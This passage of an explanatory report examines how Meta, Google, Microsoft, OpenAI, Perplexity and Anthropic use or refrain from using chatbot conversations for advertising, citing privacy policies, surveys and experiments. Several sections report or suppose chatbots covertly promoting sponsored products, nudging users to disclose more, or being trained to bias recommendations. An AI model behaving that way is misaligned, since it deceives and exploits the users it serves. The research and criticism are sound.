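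A year later, Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, reported on a job advertisement from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, an independent news organization, had found that Google wanted to develop systems that would analyze Gemini conversations for commercial opportunities and suggest matching ads, selected partly using chat history. There is no launch date, and companies sometimes advertise jobs for projects they later abandon, so this is evidence only of what Google intends.

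Google had also revised its Gemini notice by 26 October. According to Dosi, the newer version says that chats do not influence ads by default, and a planned feature that connects them to AI Search could let them influence ads in Search. If that is right, the addition of "by default" is important because a person might connect Gemini to Search to get better answers and thereby move their chats from a product with no personalized ads to one that has them.

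Unlike Meta's approach, this would require people to turn something on first. Whether this amounted to meaningful consent would depend on how clearly Google mentioned ads on the screen where they made the choice.

### The two kinds of ads in Copilot

In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* noted that Microsoft had long included search ads in Copilot, formerly called Bing Chat, and was planning ads based on a whole conversation rather than just the latest prompt.

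The current Copilot app dates from 18 August 2026. Microsoft says that people who use it without a subscription to Microsoft 365, its package of office software, may see ads in it. There are two kinds:

- Generic ads depend on the most recent content of the current conversation and do not use past chats.
- Personalized ads may also use chat history, saved memories and other Microsoft data that the person has "chosen to share".

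If the woman in Denver asks Copilot about winter boots on Monday, a generic ad and a personalized ad could both be for boots. If she asks for a pasta recipe on Thursday, a generic ad might be for olive oil, but a personalized one could still be for boots because Copilot has kept Monday's conversation.

Copilot users can turn off a setting called "Allow ads personalization" to see only generic ads in Copilot. This gives them more control over how their past conversations are used than Meta does. They still see ads in the chat, and a generic ad can be unwelcome, such as one for a loan under an answer about missed payments.

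Microsoft does not state in its privacy controls whether ad personalization is on by default. It explains how to turn the setting off, which suggests that it is on for at least some users, but the phrase "chosen to share" could mean that users have to agree to something first.

Other Copilot settings are easy to mistake for this one. Turning off "Saved memories" stops Copilot from saving new details but doesn't automatically delete old ones, which Microsoft may use to personalize ads. "One shared experience" controls whether activity on Microsoft's search engine Bing, its browser Edge and its news site MSN influences Copilot, and whether Copilot chats influence what people see on those services. Microsoft warns that this setting does not control personalized ads in Copilot.

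### What Microsoft leaves unclear

Microsoft gives the example of someone who talks to Copilot about a vacation and then sees related content on Bing and MSN, but it does not make clear whether "content" includes ads. In an FAQ for the earlier app, Microsoft said it would use Copilot conversations to help personalize "the ads you already receive", which could mean ads in Copilot or ads anywhere on its services. The app's settings also covered personalized ads "in Copilot and other Microsoft services", but Microsoft did not specify which data it used for each.

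Using a Copilot chat to choose an ad on MSN would be very similar to what Meta does. The safest way to prevent it is to use Microsoft's privacy dashboard to turn off personalized advertising across all the company's services, because the setting inside Copilot covers only the ads people see there.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft uses sensitive topics to personalize ads. Microsoft said in the earlier list that it designed Copilot not to personalize its "interactions" based on topics such as health, political affiliation and sexual orientation, and that it filtered such content out of past conversations. The optional Copilot Health feature is an exception, because it uses health information with the person's permission. Microsoft did not say that the same filter applied to ads.

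If a person told both assistants about an illness, Meta's explicit commitment would cover ads but not recommended posts, while Microsoft's would cover the assistant's behavior. In the same list, Microsoft advises people not to share sensitive information that they would not want it to use. Microsoft may well exclude sensitive topics from ads too, but people would need to find that in another document.

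Microsoft is clearer about age than Meta was in its October 2025 announcement. It doesn't show personalized ads in Copilot to people under 18, whatever their settings. The rule still allows generic ads, so a 15-year-old might see one that matches their latest question. The rule also depends on Microsoft knowing the person's age, and in the earlier list it applied to "authenticated" (signed-in) users.

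In the earlier app, conversations could influence ads only if the person allowed personalized ads and had Copilot's general personalization turned on. That personalization was on by default where Microsoft offered it, but it was not available in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. In "certain countries", Microsoft also asked people whether they wanted personalized ads in Copilot. It did not name those countries, although asking first would fit the EU's consent rules.

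Microsoft's list of excluded countries has little in common with Meta's. Both companies left out South Korea. But Microsoft offered Copilot personalization in the EU, where Meta held back its chat policy, and withheld it in Brazil, which Meta is not known to have exempted. The companies face the same laws in each place, so the differences probably come from how they designed their products and how much legal risk they accept. A consent screen could explain why Microsoft was able to include the EU.

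Microsoft also told people about personalization more persistently than Meta did. The earlier app showed a notice with an opt-out link at the start of a person's first few conversations and periodically after that, so people saw it when they were about to share something. But the notice covered Copilot's general personalization, and ads had a separate setting.

### Senator Markey's letters

On 22 January 2026, Senator Markey, who had questioned Meta about its chatbots in 2023, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI about ads and AI conversations (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He did not include Amazon or TikTok. OpenAI had announced six days earlier that it would test ads in ChatGPT.

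Markey worried that people might form emotional bonds with chatbots and then trust a paid recommendation as if it came from a friend. He also warned that companies could disguise ads as ordinary answers, or accept payment to train a model more heavily on certain commercial content, which would bias its recommendations in a way users could not detect.

In his letter to OpenAI, Markey (2026) asked how the company would keep ads out of sensitive conversations, and whether it would process information from those conversations for advertising. These are separate issues, because a company can refuse to show ads during a conversation about mental health and still use that conversation to choose an ad the next day. Markey described this second kind of "spillover" as predictable, given how targeted advertising works.

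He asked the other six companies whether they used, or planned to use, the content of conversations for advertising, "including sensitive or personal information", and whether they excluded any categories of data. He also asked them to commit to:

- keeping children's and teenagers' data out of targeted advertising
- showing no ads or paid recommendations to children and teenagers in their chatbots

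In his letter to Meta, Markey wrote that the company had "announced plans" to use chatbot conversations for ads on its other platforms, although the policy had already been in force for more than five weeks. He asked whether Meta used conversations in this way but did not ask why people could not opt out. The lack of an opt-out is the clearest difference between Meta's policy and those of Google and Microsoft.

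In his letter to OpenAI, Markey also described the company's plan as the first decision by a major AI company to put ads in a chatbot. Microsoft had already done so, as Privacy International's 2024 article shows. Markey may not have considered Microsoft a major AI company in the same sense, but he wrote to Microsoft the same day.

He asked for written answers by 12 February. A letter from one senator cannot compel a company to respond, and any replies are not covered here. The companies' own documents do answer some of the questions, however:

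| Markey's question | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Are there ads in the chatbot? | Tests in AI Mode; "no current plans" for Gemini in December 2025 | Yes, for people without Microsoft 365 |
| Do conversations inform ads? | In Search, yes; in Gemini, not as of August 2026 | Yes, depending on settings |
| Are any categories excluded? | Sensitive categories | Not stated for ads |
| Will teenagers see ads? | Not stated | No personalized ads under 18 |

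Markey's questions about placing ads and about showing them to teenagers named only Gemini, so Google could have answered both without mentioning AI Mode. His question about the content of users' conversations was broader and would have been harder to answer without discussing Search.

The documents are less useful for learning whether advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's answers. Privacy notices explain what a company does with people's data, but a company could be paid to train its model to favor one boot brand without using any data about the person asking for a recommendation. That person could turn off every ad setting that Google and Microsoft offer and still get a biased answer, which is why Markey asked about commercial agreements separately.

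## What OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic say about chatbot data

Meta, Google and Microsoft sold ads before they had chatbots, whereas OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic have an assistant as their main product. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, tried ads and then dropped them. Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads.

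All three companies currently do better than Meta at letting people refuse to have their conversations influence ads and still use the assistant, but some of their commitments are firmer than others. Binding terms are rules in the documents that govern a service, such as its privacy policy or terms of service, while public statements are help pages, blog posts and executives' remarks. The FTC can treat a false claim in either as deceptive, but a company can abandon a public statement without revising its terms.

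### Which conversations select ads in ChatGPT

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a plan to test ads, along with the US launch of Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. The tests began on 9 February with adults on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI does not show ads to people on its more expensive Plus and Pro plans or to business and education accounts.

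These are in-chat ads, which usually appear below an answer. The most detailed account of how OpenAI chooses them is OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page that the company was still updating in October 2026. The main signals depend on a setting called "Personalize ads":

| Information about the person | Setting on | Setting off |
|---|---|---|
| Current chat | Used | Used |
| General location and language | Used | Used |
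| Past chats and saved memories | Used, unless turned off separately | Not used |
| Ads the person hid or engaged with | Used | Not used |

Suppose the woman in Denver asks ChatGPT about winter boots and opens a new chat a week later to plan a weekend away. The ad under her travel plans could be for boots if the setting is on, but if it is off, OpenAI would have to base the ad on what she says about the weekend. Turning the setting off makes less difference for someone who keeps one long chat going for months, because everything in it belongs to the current chat.

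OpenAI's help page gives no cut-off date for using past chats to personalize ads. Meta reportedly excluded conversations from before its policy began, but people who confided in ChatGPT in 2025, when it had no ads, have no such assurance. If OpenAI does use those older chats, the FTC's concern about retroactive changes would be more relevant to OpenAI than to Meta.

Advertisers receive totals, such as how many people saw or clicked on an ad. OpenAI says advertisers never get chats, memories, names, email addresses, IP addresses or precise locations. If someone messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only those messages. OpenAI also says it "may explore additional measurement insights", so the reports could become more detailed.

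### What ChatGPT users can refuse

People who turn off "Personalize ads" can stay on the same ChatGPT plan. OpenAI then stops using their past chats to choose ads, but it still uses the current chat.

They can go further in several ways:

- People on the Free plan can choose an ad-free version with fewer messages and no access to some tools, such as image generation.
- They can pay for Plus or Pro.
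- They can use Temporary Chat, which shows no ads and does not use or update memory.

Users on the Free plan can avoid ads by accepting lower limits. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, see ads and would have to give up their subscription to get that option.

When people on the ad-free version reach a limit, ChatGPT may offer to turn ads back on in return for more access. The help page doesn't exclude chats from the ad-free period, so if the person accepts the offer and has personalization on, those chats could presumably influence ads like other past chats.

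It is less clear whether people must agree to ad personalization first. Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI’s Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds* interpreted OpenAI's January principles to mean that personalization was on by default, but Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a prompt that lets people decline it. OpenAI may use different defaults in different places. It does not yet offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and its *EU privacy policy* allows them only "to the extent it is available to you".

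OpenAI has introduced ads in the United Kingdom and South Korea, two countries Meta excluded from its chat policy at launch. ChatGPT's personalization setting may have made this easier, because users in both countries have the right to refuse some advertising uses of their data.

### Sensitive topics and teenagers in ChatGPT

OpenAI does not allow ads near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. This rule restricts where ads appear, whereas Meta's restricts which topics it uses to choose ads. On its help page, OpenAI doesn't rule out the "spillover" that Senator Markey asked about in January. This means that if a man tells ChatGPT he is depressed, the chat could still influence an ad he sees the next day.

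OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), in the version dated 10 September, offers some protection by stating that OpenAI doesn't process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". This would make it hard for OpenAI to label the man as depressed for advertising purposes. It is less clear whether it would stop an ad system from using the chat without assigning a label. The help page neither names debt and divorce as sensitive nor excludes them.

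OpenAI says it shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It identifies these accounts using account information and, where available, software that predicts age from signals such as when a person uses ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss. The software will sometimes mistake a teenager for an adult. Teenagers can also see ads when they are logged out, since there is no account to check, although OpenAI says those ads are suitable for all audiences.

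### How OpenAI has changed its terms

The launch terms are in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Several limits had become looser by October:

- OpenAI limited the first test to logged-in users. It now also shows ads to people who are logged out.
- There were no ads in image generation at first, according to Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide from a company that sells ad-blocking software. OpenAI is now testing ads that appear while people wait for an image.
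- In February, OpenAI kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The current rule drops the word "regulated" and refers to "personal health", which may allow ads beside a general question about vitamins.

OpenAI's core terms have stayed the same. Past chats and memories can influence ads, people can turn that off, and OpenAI keeps conversations from advertisers.

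The changes to the privacy policy matter more for data from outside ChatGPT. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reports that the 30 April version was the first to state explicitly that OpenAI receives purchase information from advertisers. In the May version, OpenAI wrote that it "may receive" this information for purposes including measuring and improving ads. By September, OpenAI had changed "may receive" to "receive" and could use the information for any purpose described in the policy, including personalizing ads.

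If the woman in Denver buys boots from an advertiser that reports the sale, the September policy therefore appears to let OpenAI use the purchase to choose her next ad, subject to her settings. OpenAI does not list purchases among the signals on its help page and describes ads there as using "information that stays within ChatGPT". That may be accurate today, but the policy is binding and permits OpenAI to use more than the help page describes.

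OpenAI also changed what data it shares to advertise its own products. Infinity Compliance quotes an earlier policy in which OpenAI said it did not "share" personal data for advertising based on people's activity across different companies' services. OpenAI now shares some data with social networks and advertising platforms so that it can, for example, show people on the Free plan an ad for Pro on another site. It says this data includes coded versions of email addresses and whether someone has signed up for ChatGPT, but not conversations or uploaded files. People can opt out with a separate setting called "Marketing Privacy".

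EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* called the April update a departure from OpenAI's promise never to sell users' data to advertisers, but acknowledged that the policy doesn't authorize sales. "Departure" seems too strong, since OpenAI dropped its promise about sharing data but still says it does not sell personal data.

### Perplexity's plans for ads and its retreat

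Perplexity was among the first AI companies to test ads, in 2024. In April 2025, its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said on a podcast that one reason to build a web browser was to "get data even outside the app to better understand you", according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *Perplexity CEO Says Its Browser Will Track Everything Users Do Online*. He said that many questions to AI assistants are about work, while purchases and hotels reveal more about a person.

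According to It's FOSS, Srinivas wanted to use "all the context" to build a better profile of each user and perhaps show ads in Perplexity's Discover feed. Like Meta's ads, these would appear outside the conversation. Futurism reports that he also said users could probably trust a company that showed them relevant sponsored content if it was "super personalized".

Perplexity then moved away from advertising. It stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025, EMARKETER reports, and in February 2026 its executives told the *Financial Times* that they had no plans for further advertising. One of them said that ads made users question every answer, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"*. This explanation is favorable to the company, which had also struggled to make money from ads.

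Perplexity now has less need for ads. NDTV Profit's *'We Don't Talk About Finances'* reports that its annualized revenue passed $1 billion in November 2026, up from less than $250 million at the start of the year. CEO Aravind Srinivas credits much of the growth to Computer, a tool that carries out multistep tasks and charges heavy users extra.

Perplexity's written position on conversations is less clear. ConductAtlas' *Perplexity Privacy Policy* (2026), a change record dated 23 July, reports that the company added a statement that it does not sell personal data or send queries, prompts or conversations to advertisers. On 15 August, ConductAtlas recorded that Perplexity had removed the statement from the top of the document. Perplexity may just have reorganized its legal pages. ConductAtlas noted similar additions to two other Perplexity legal documents on 23 July, which suggests that the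 text was a shared introduction.

Even if Perplexity still makes this promise elsewhere, the promise would not prevent the advertising Srinivas described, because Perplexity could match ads to people itself, as Meta does. According to Terms.Law, Perplexity's browser, Comet, also records browsing history, and its privacy notice covers sensitive information that people include in their prompts. Terms.Law's assessment is automated, so it is weak evidence of what the notice permits.

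A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 31 March 2026 alleges that trackers on Perplexity's site gave Meta and Google full access to users' conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026). The allegation is unproven, but if it is true, someone who chose Perplexity to avoid Meta AI could still have had their questions influence ads on Instagram.

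### Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads

On 4 February 2026, five days before OpenAI began its test, Anthropic wrote in its blog post *Claude is a space to think* that "Claude will remain ad-free." The company ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that users had not asked for.

Anthropic gives the example of a person who says they have trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic also argued that ads reward a company for keeping people in the chat longer, even when a short answer would help them more. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so the post is marketing as well as a commitment.

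Anthropic's promise is mainly about ads in Claude. On data, the company stated an aim of expanding access "without selling our users' attention or data to advertisers". Its privacy policy allows some sharing of personal data to promote its own products. ConductAtlas (2026) quotes a clause from May that lets people opt out of this sharing, and another in which Anthropic says it does not "sell" personal data as the law defines the term.

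Neither quoted clause specifies whether "personal data" includes conversations. OpenAI, by contrast, says explicitly that it does not share conversations with its marketing partners. Anthropic has since revised its policy, and the changes in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) took effect for consumer accounts on 8 July.

### How easily each company could change course

| Company | Can people refuse ad use and keep the assistant? | Main basis for the answer |
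|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not in general | Privacy policy and a statement to MLex |
| OpenAI | Yes for past chats; for the current chat, only by avoiding ads | Help page, with a general term in the privacy policy |
| Perplexity | It has no current plans for ads | Executives' remarks |
| Anthropic | Claude has no ads | Blog post |

OpenAI makes the most detailed commitments, but most of them are on a help page. In its binding policy, OpenAI says that it personalizes ads "subject to your settings" but doesn't specify what those settings must cover. The company could therefore start using past chats when personalization is off, or allow ads near more topics, by editing the help page.

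OpenAI could also change the policy itself fairly easily. It promises only to publish the new version and its effective date, unless the law requires another kind of notice. Meta, by contrast, commits to notifying users before it makes material changes.

OpenAI promises on the help page that it will "always" offer a way to avoid ads, including a free one. Such a clear promise would be difficult to abandon quietly. But the company has not promised how many messages the free option will include, so it could make that option much less useful without breaking the promise.

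Executives' remarks are weak evidence of what a company will do. In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort, but he confirmed their arrival in ChatGPT less than two years later, according to Storyboard18. Perplexity did the opposite, dropping ads within a year of Srinivas's plan for highly personalized ones, and it could bring them back just as quickly.

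Anthropic could reverse its position with another blog post. It said it would be "transparent about our reasons" if it needed to revisit the decision, which does not commit it to advance notice or an opt-out. The post also contains no promise that conversations people had while Claude was ad-free would stay out of any later advertising system. A reversal would embarrass Anthropic, which has used the absence of ads to distinguish itself from competitors, but financial pressure could grow. In November, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

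## Public reaction and the arguments on each side

Most published reaction to Meta's December 2025 policy was critical. Academics and privacy companies worried about how much people tell chatbots, while many social media users shared a false claim about their private messages. Marketing analysts liked the policy's commercial potential but also warned about privacy.

### Reactions from the press, academics and industry

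9to5Mac reported that Meta would start using "almost anything you share in a chat with AI" to target ads, then listed the excluded topics. That summary is fair, because the exclusions don't cover debt, divorce or many other topics.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who has written about the risks of language models, told Roytburg that Meta was exploiting an "illusion of privacy". She said people treat a chatbot as a neutral listener, although they are handing data to a company. She also worried that chatbots might start nudging people to disclose things that make them easier to target, and that Meta would have more reason to keep them talking.

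Meta called the change a "natural progression" and said ads would not appear inside chatbot conversations. That doesn't answer Bender's argument, because Meta can profit from what people disclose wherever it shows the ads. But she described an incentive and gave no evidence in her published remarks that Meta had acted on it.

Proton, which sells a rival assistant, Lumo, argued that chats are "inherently more intimate" than likes or comments, and that Meta could use them to tell when people are stressed, lonely or impulsive. It also called conversations "fair game for advertisers", which wrongly suggests that advertisers can read them.

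EMARKETER's *Meta will tap AI conversations to personalize ads, raising new privacy questions* also describes chats as valuable, but as an opportunity for advertisers. It describes a conversation as a more powerful signal than a like or a follow because it captures what someone is considering at that moment. Neither Proton nor EMARKETER measured this, but agreement between a privacy company and a marketing research firm makes it harder for Meta to present chats as just "another signal".

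The most sympathetic academic comment came from Iyer, an assistant professor of advertising quoted in University of Colorado Boulder's *Prompt Response* (2026). Iyer called ads on AI tools "inevitable" because Google and Facebook already make money from ads and language models are expensive to build. Iyer was discussing tools like ChatGPT in general, not endorsing Meta's decision to offer no opt-out.

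Trust was still an issue when Meta launched its Muse agents the following September. Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Can Meta be trusted with user data to power its AI agents?* that Meta had begun a publicity campaign to reassure users about their data, but that its record would make them hard to reassure.

### What surveys have asked

Few surveys ask about using chatbot conversations to choose ads shown elsewhere. The closest one is by Adblock Plus, which makes ad-blocking software, and appears in Compare the Cloud's *Inside the AI ad economy*. The polling company Ipsos asked about ads in AI search results. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* describes that survey, and EMARKETER's *Ads in AI Search Results Would Undermine Trust* (2026) gives its method. EMARKETER's *Most genAI users reject AI ads and shopping agents alike* covers a survey by Mod7 Research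 Strategy. DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes on privacy, published its own results in *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots*.

| Survey | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adblock Plus, 2026, US adults | Use of private AI conversations to target ads | 72% concerned |
| Ipsos, January 2026, 1,085 US adults | Ads in AI search results | 63% would trust the results less |
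| Mod7, January 2026, 1,068 US adults | AI ads and AI shopping agents | 46% of AI assistant users resist both |
| DuckDuckGo | Use of conversations to train AI | 58% uncomfortable, including 30% "very uncomfortable" |

The 72% figure is the most relevant, but it comes from a company that benefits when people dislike ads. If the question described the conversations as "private", that word may have increased the number. "Concerned" could also cover anything from mild unease to a decision to stop using chatbots.

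The Ipsos result has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.6 percentage points, so a clear majority expected to lose some trust. However, Ipsos asked about ads placed in the results. Someone could distrust an answer that contains an ad but not mind an ad on Instagram the next day.

Christy Harris, Meta's privacy manager, claimed that people already assumed their chats influenced ads. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 53% of respondents did not know, or were not sure, that companies may train AI on their conversations, according to CyberInsider. This doesn't disprove Harris's claim, because people might well be more familiar with targeted ads than with AI training, but it suggests that Meta should have had evidence for the claim before relying on it.

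### The false claim about private messages

On 9 November 2025, a post on X claimed that Meta would "start reading your DMs" (direct messages) on 16 December and feed every conversation, photo and voice message into AI for profit. The post had 1.6 million views ten days later, according to Briceño's (2025) fact-check for PolitiFact. BetaNews' *No, Meta is not going to use your DMs to train AI* found a nearly identical message on Instagram and Threads with more than 100,000 likes.

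The claim gave the right date but was wrong about which conversations the policy covers. Briceño concluded that the new policy would not put people's direct messages, photos and voice messages into Meta's AI, because the policy concerns what people say to Meta AI. DFRAC's *Will META Read Users’ Private Messages?* also called the claim misleading.

Meta told the fact-checking site Snopes that the update "isn't about DMs at all", in a statement reproduced by Social Media Today. The company said it does not train its AI on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with the AI. WhatsApp users can turn off the option to talk to Meta AI in a chat, but Briceño notes that they have to do this separately for each chat.

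Some versions of the rumor also said that people could opt out. The X post linked to a form that, as Briceño explains, only lets people report that Meta AI has included someone's personal information in an answer. People who submitted it may have thought they had protected their messages, which the policy did not cover, and kept confiding in Meta AI, even though the policy did cover those conversations.

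Krystyna Sikora, a research analyst at the German Marshall Fund, told Briceño that technology companies' lack of transparency causes confusion and helps false information spread. Meta's notice about using information "in new ways" probably added to the confusion, because the phrase could mean almost anything.

Some news reports blurred the same distinction. In a passage about personal messages, The News International's *Meta AI ads policy raises privacy concerns across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp* (2026) said that Meta could use "metadata" such as keywords and topics from conversations for ads. But keywords and topics are content, and Meta does not list the content of personal messages among the data it uses for personalization. The article also said that people who ask about health will see health ads, which contradicts Meta's list of excluded topics.

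Meta's policy has allowed it to use metadata about messages since July 2026, but that change came months after the rumor and does not let Meta choose ads based on what friends write to each other.

### The case for the policy

Meta mainly argues that chatting about hiking shows an interest in hiking, just as liking a hiking page does. If a user accepts boot ads based on the pages she likes, it is not obvious why she should object to boot ads based on a question she asks the chatbot.

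Bender replies that Meta used to watch whom people connected with and what their communities were doing, whereas now it uses what they say directly to the company. A like is also often visible to others, so users have a reason to think before they click.

Search engines are a better comparison for Meta. People type private worries into them, and search companies have long used those queries for ads. But a conversation can draw out details that a search would not. *Advertising in the Age of AI Conversations*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, gives the example of someone who would once have searched for "musicals in NYC". With a chatbot, that person might go on to ask which shows have Sunday matinees that end before 5 p.m., perhaps because they have a flight to catch. The comparison also doesn't justify withholding an opt-out, since Google lets people stop their searches from being used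 to personalize ads.

Another argument is that people will see ads anyway, so the ads might as well be useful. Harris gave the example of a family planning a vacation, who might see travel videos and hotel ads. Many people would prefer those to ads for things they will never buy.

A relevant ad still isn't always good for the person who sees it. For example, an ad for an expensive loan can be shown to someone who can't pay the rent. Proton warned that better targeting could help scammers reach people at vulnerable moments. An opt-out would let people who like relevant ads keep them.

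The argument about cost is stronger. Language models are expensive to run, and Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta AI would eventually make money from ads or subscriptions. EMARKETER pointed out that even small improvements in personalization can be worth very large sums at Meta's scale, so using chats to personalize ads could help substantially to cover the cost of the assistant.

Meta has other ways to pay for a free assistant. It could show ads based only on the current question, or rely on the other data it already uses for ads. It could also charge people who refuse to have their chats used for ads, as it charges UK users for ad-free Facebook and Instagram. Meta has not published how much revenue it would lose if people could opt out, so it is hard to judge whether a free assistant depends on using everyone's chats.

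### The case against it

Critics mainly argue that people confide in chatbots because the software talks like a friend. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. Among self-described AI enthusiasts, the figure was 56%. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, argue that people who turn to chatbots for life advice and emotional support can easily forget that companies build chatbots to make a profit.

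Meta can reply that it told people about the change, that it excludes subjects such as health, and that adults know a company runs the chatbot. Most AI users in the survey also had not shared such secrets. These points are reasonable when someone asks Meta AI about boots, but weaker when someone talks to it about their marriage months after dismissing a notification. A short reminder in the chat would help that person more than an email in October.

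Critics also say that a conversation reveals more about a person than a click does. Tang and Shin suggest that someone who asks for help with an essay on American fiction could be a high school student, and that someone who asks for quick weeknight recipes could be a working parent. These are only guesses, since a retired teacher might ask for either, but an ad system can profit from guesses that are right slightly more often than chance.

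One conversation probably reveals more than one click, but it is less clear that a year of conversations reveals more than a year of clicks, searches and videos. In the small Indian study described earlier, YouTube searches were a better guide to people's religion than their ChatGPT histories. The stronger version of the argument is that Meta can combine chats with all the other data it has.

Another objection is that people who expect ads may say less and so get worse help. Someone who needs to move because of debt might not mention the debt, and the assistant would then recommend apartments they can't afford. Some people already hide personal details from AI companies. PPC Land's *Only 18% of Americans trust AI with their data* reports that 31% of Americans surveyed by Cloaked, a privacy company, had given an AI platform a fake name or birthday. The survey does not show that ads were the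 reason.

Overall chatbot use has continued to grow. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although the wording of the question changed. Meta AI has also gained daily users, according to Zuckerberg. Neither increase shows how the ad policy affected use, because people may have come for better models. User counts also don't measure whether people tell Meta AI less than before.

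Meta could use its own records to check whether the policy made people less willing to raise personal subjects with its chatbot. It could compare how often people raised them before and after 16 December 2025, in countries the policy covers and in places it left out, such as the UK. If personal questions fell only where the policy applied, ads would be a likely cause. The comparison would still miss people who never heard about the change, because they would have no reason to hold back. They might be the most upset to find out later.

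### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why the two sides disagree. Under this theory, information should flow according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. The results are equally sensitive in both cases, but only sending them to the employer breaks the norms of medicine.

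The theory describes a flow of information by five features. In the example below, the woman in Denver asks Meta AI for advice about her divorce, and Meta uses the conversation to choose an ad.

| Feature | When she asks for advice | When Meta chooses an ad |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | She and her husband | She and her husband |
| Sender | She | Meta's assistant |
| Recipient | Meta's assistant | Meta's ad system |
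| Type of information | Her account of the marriage | Interests or predictions based on it |
| Transmission principle (the terms of the exchange) | She shares it to get advice | Meta uses it for ads, and she cannot refuse |

Meta could argue that the policy follows an existing norm because the setting is social media. Instagram users have seen personalized ads for years, the information stays within one company, and if Harris is right, users expected this use too.

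Critics would describe a conversation with a chatbot as asking for advice. Someone who talks to a counselor about a divorce does not expect the counselor to tell an advertising department, even one at the same company. On this view, the policy breaks a norm even though no data leaves Meta.

Each description fits some chats. Asking which boots to buy is much like asking a shop assistant, who might reasonably suggest socks too, while asking how to tell the children about a divorce is more like talking to a friend. A single rule for nearly everything people say to Meta AI therefore suits some conversations much better than others.

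Nissenbaum also evaluates a new flow of information by whether it serves the purposes of its setting, so showing that people expect a practice would not be enough to justify it. If people come to Meta AI for good advice, and ads make them less honest with it, the policy works against that purpose even if people come to expect it.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) applied the theory in a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. The researchers varied the details of short scenarios and asked whether each use of chat data was appropriate or concerning. Of the respondents, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive. The factors that mattered most were part of the transmission principle, meaning the norms and expectations for how data changes hands.

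The survey was about ChatGPT and came out before Meta announced its policy, but it suggests that Meta's main concession, excluding certain types of information, may have been the wrong one. If people care more about the terms on which a company uses their data than about the type of information, an opt-out might reassure them more than a longer list of excluded topics.

### Two experiments on ads inside chats

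Two experiments often come up in debates about chatbots and advertising. Both tested promotion inside the chatbot's answers, which Meta's policy does not involve, so only some of their results apply to it.

For *Ads That Talk Back* (2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies. They recruited 179 people in the United States and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants did tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter, then used the chatbot freely for three minutes. An early version of the paper, *GenAI Advertising* (2024), describes the method in detail.

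The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no ads, unlabeled ads or ads with a "Sponsored" link. Half of the groups used GPT-4o and the other half used the older GPT-3.5. Participants rated the GPT-4o chatbots that carried ads as more helpful than the one without ads. They also viewed products more favorably when GPT-4o promoted them without a label than in any other group. Only 51.7% of the people who had the "Sponsored" link noticed it, and two clicked on it.

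Each of the six groups had only about 30 people, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The chatbot also promoted a product whenever one was even remotely relevant, which a real company might not do.

The most relevant part for Meta is that the system inferred people's demographics, interests and personality from no more than half an hour of conversation. One participant said the profile "wasn't completely accurate" but still found it creepy. Tang and colleagues noted that a company could use such insights to target ads elsewhere, which is close to Meta's policy, but they did not test this.

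The result about labels applies less well to Instagram ads, which appear separately from the assistant's answer, so people are more likely to recognize them as ads. But people would not learn from a "Sponsored" label alone that a chat had helped select the ad.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger experiment, run in two parts with a total of 2,012 frequent e-book readers. Each person chose a book from a catalog of real Kindle titles, using either a search page or a chatbot powered by one of five recent models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

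To measure detection, the researchers asked people which books they thought the system had favored and calculated the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
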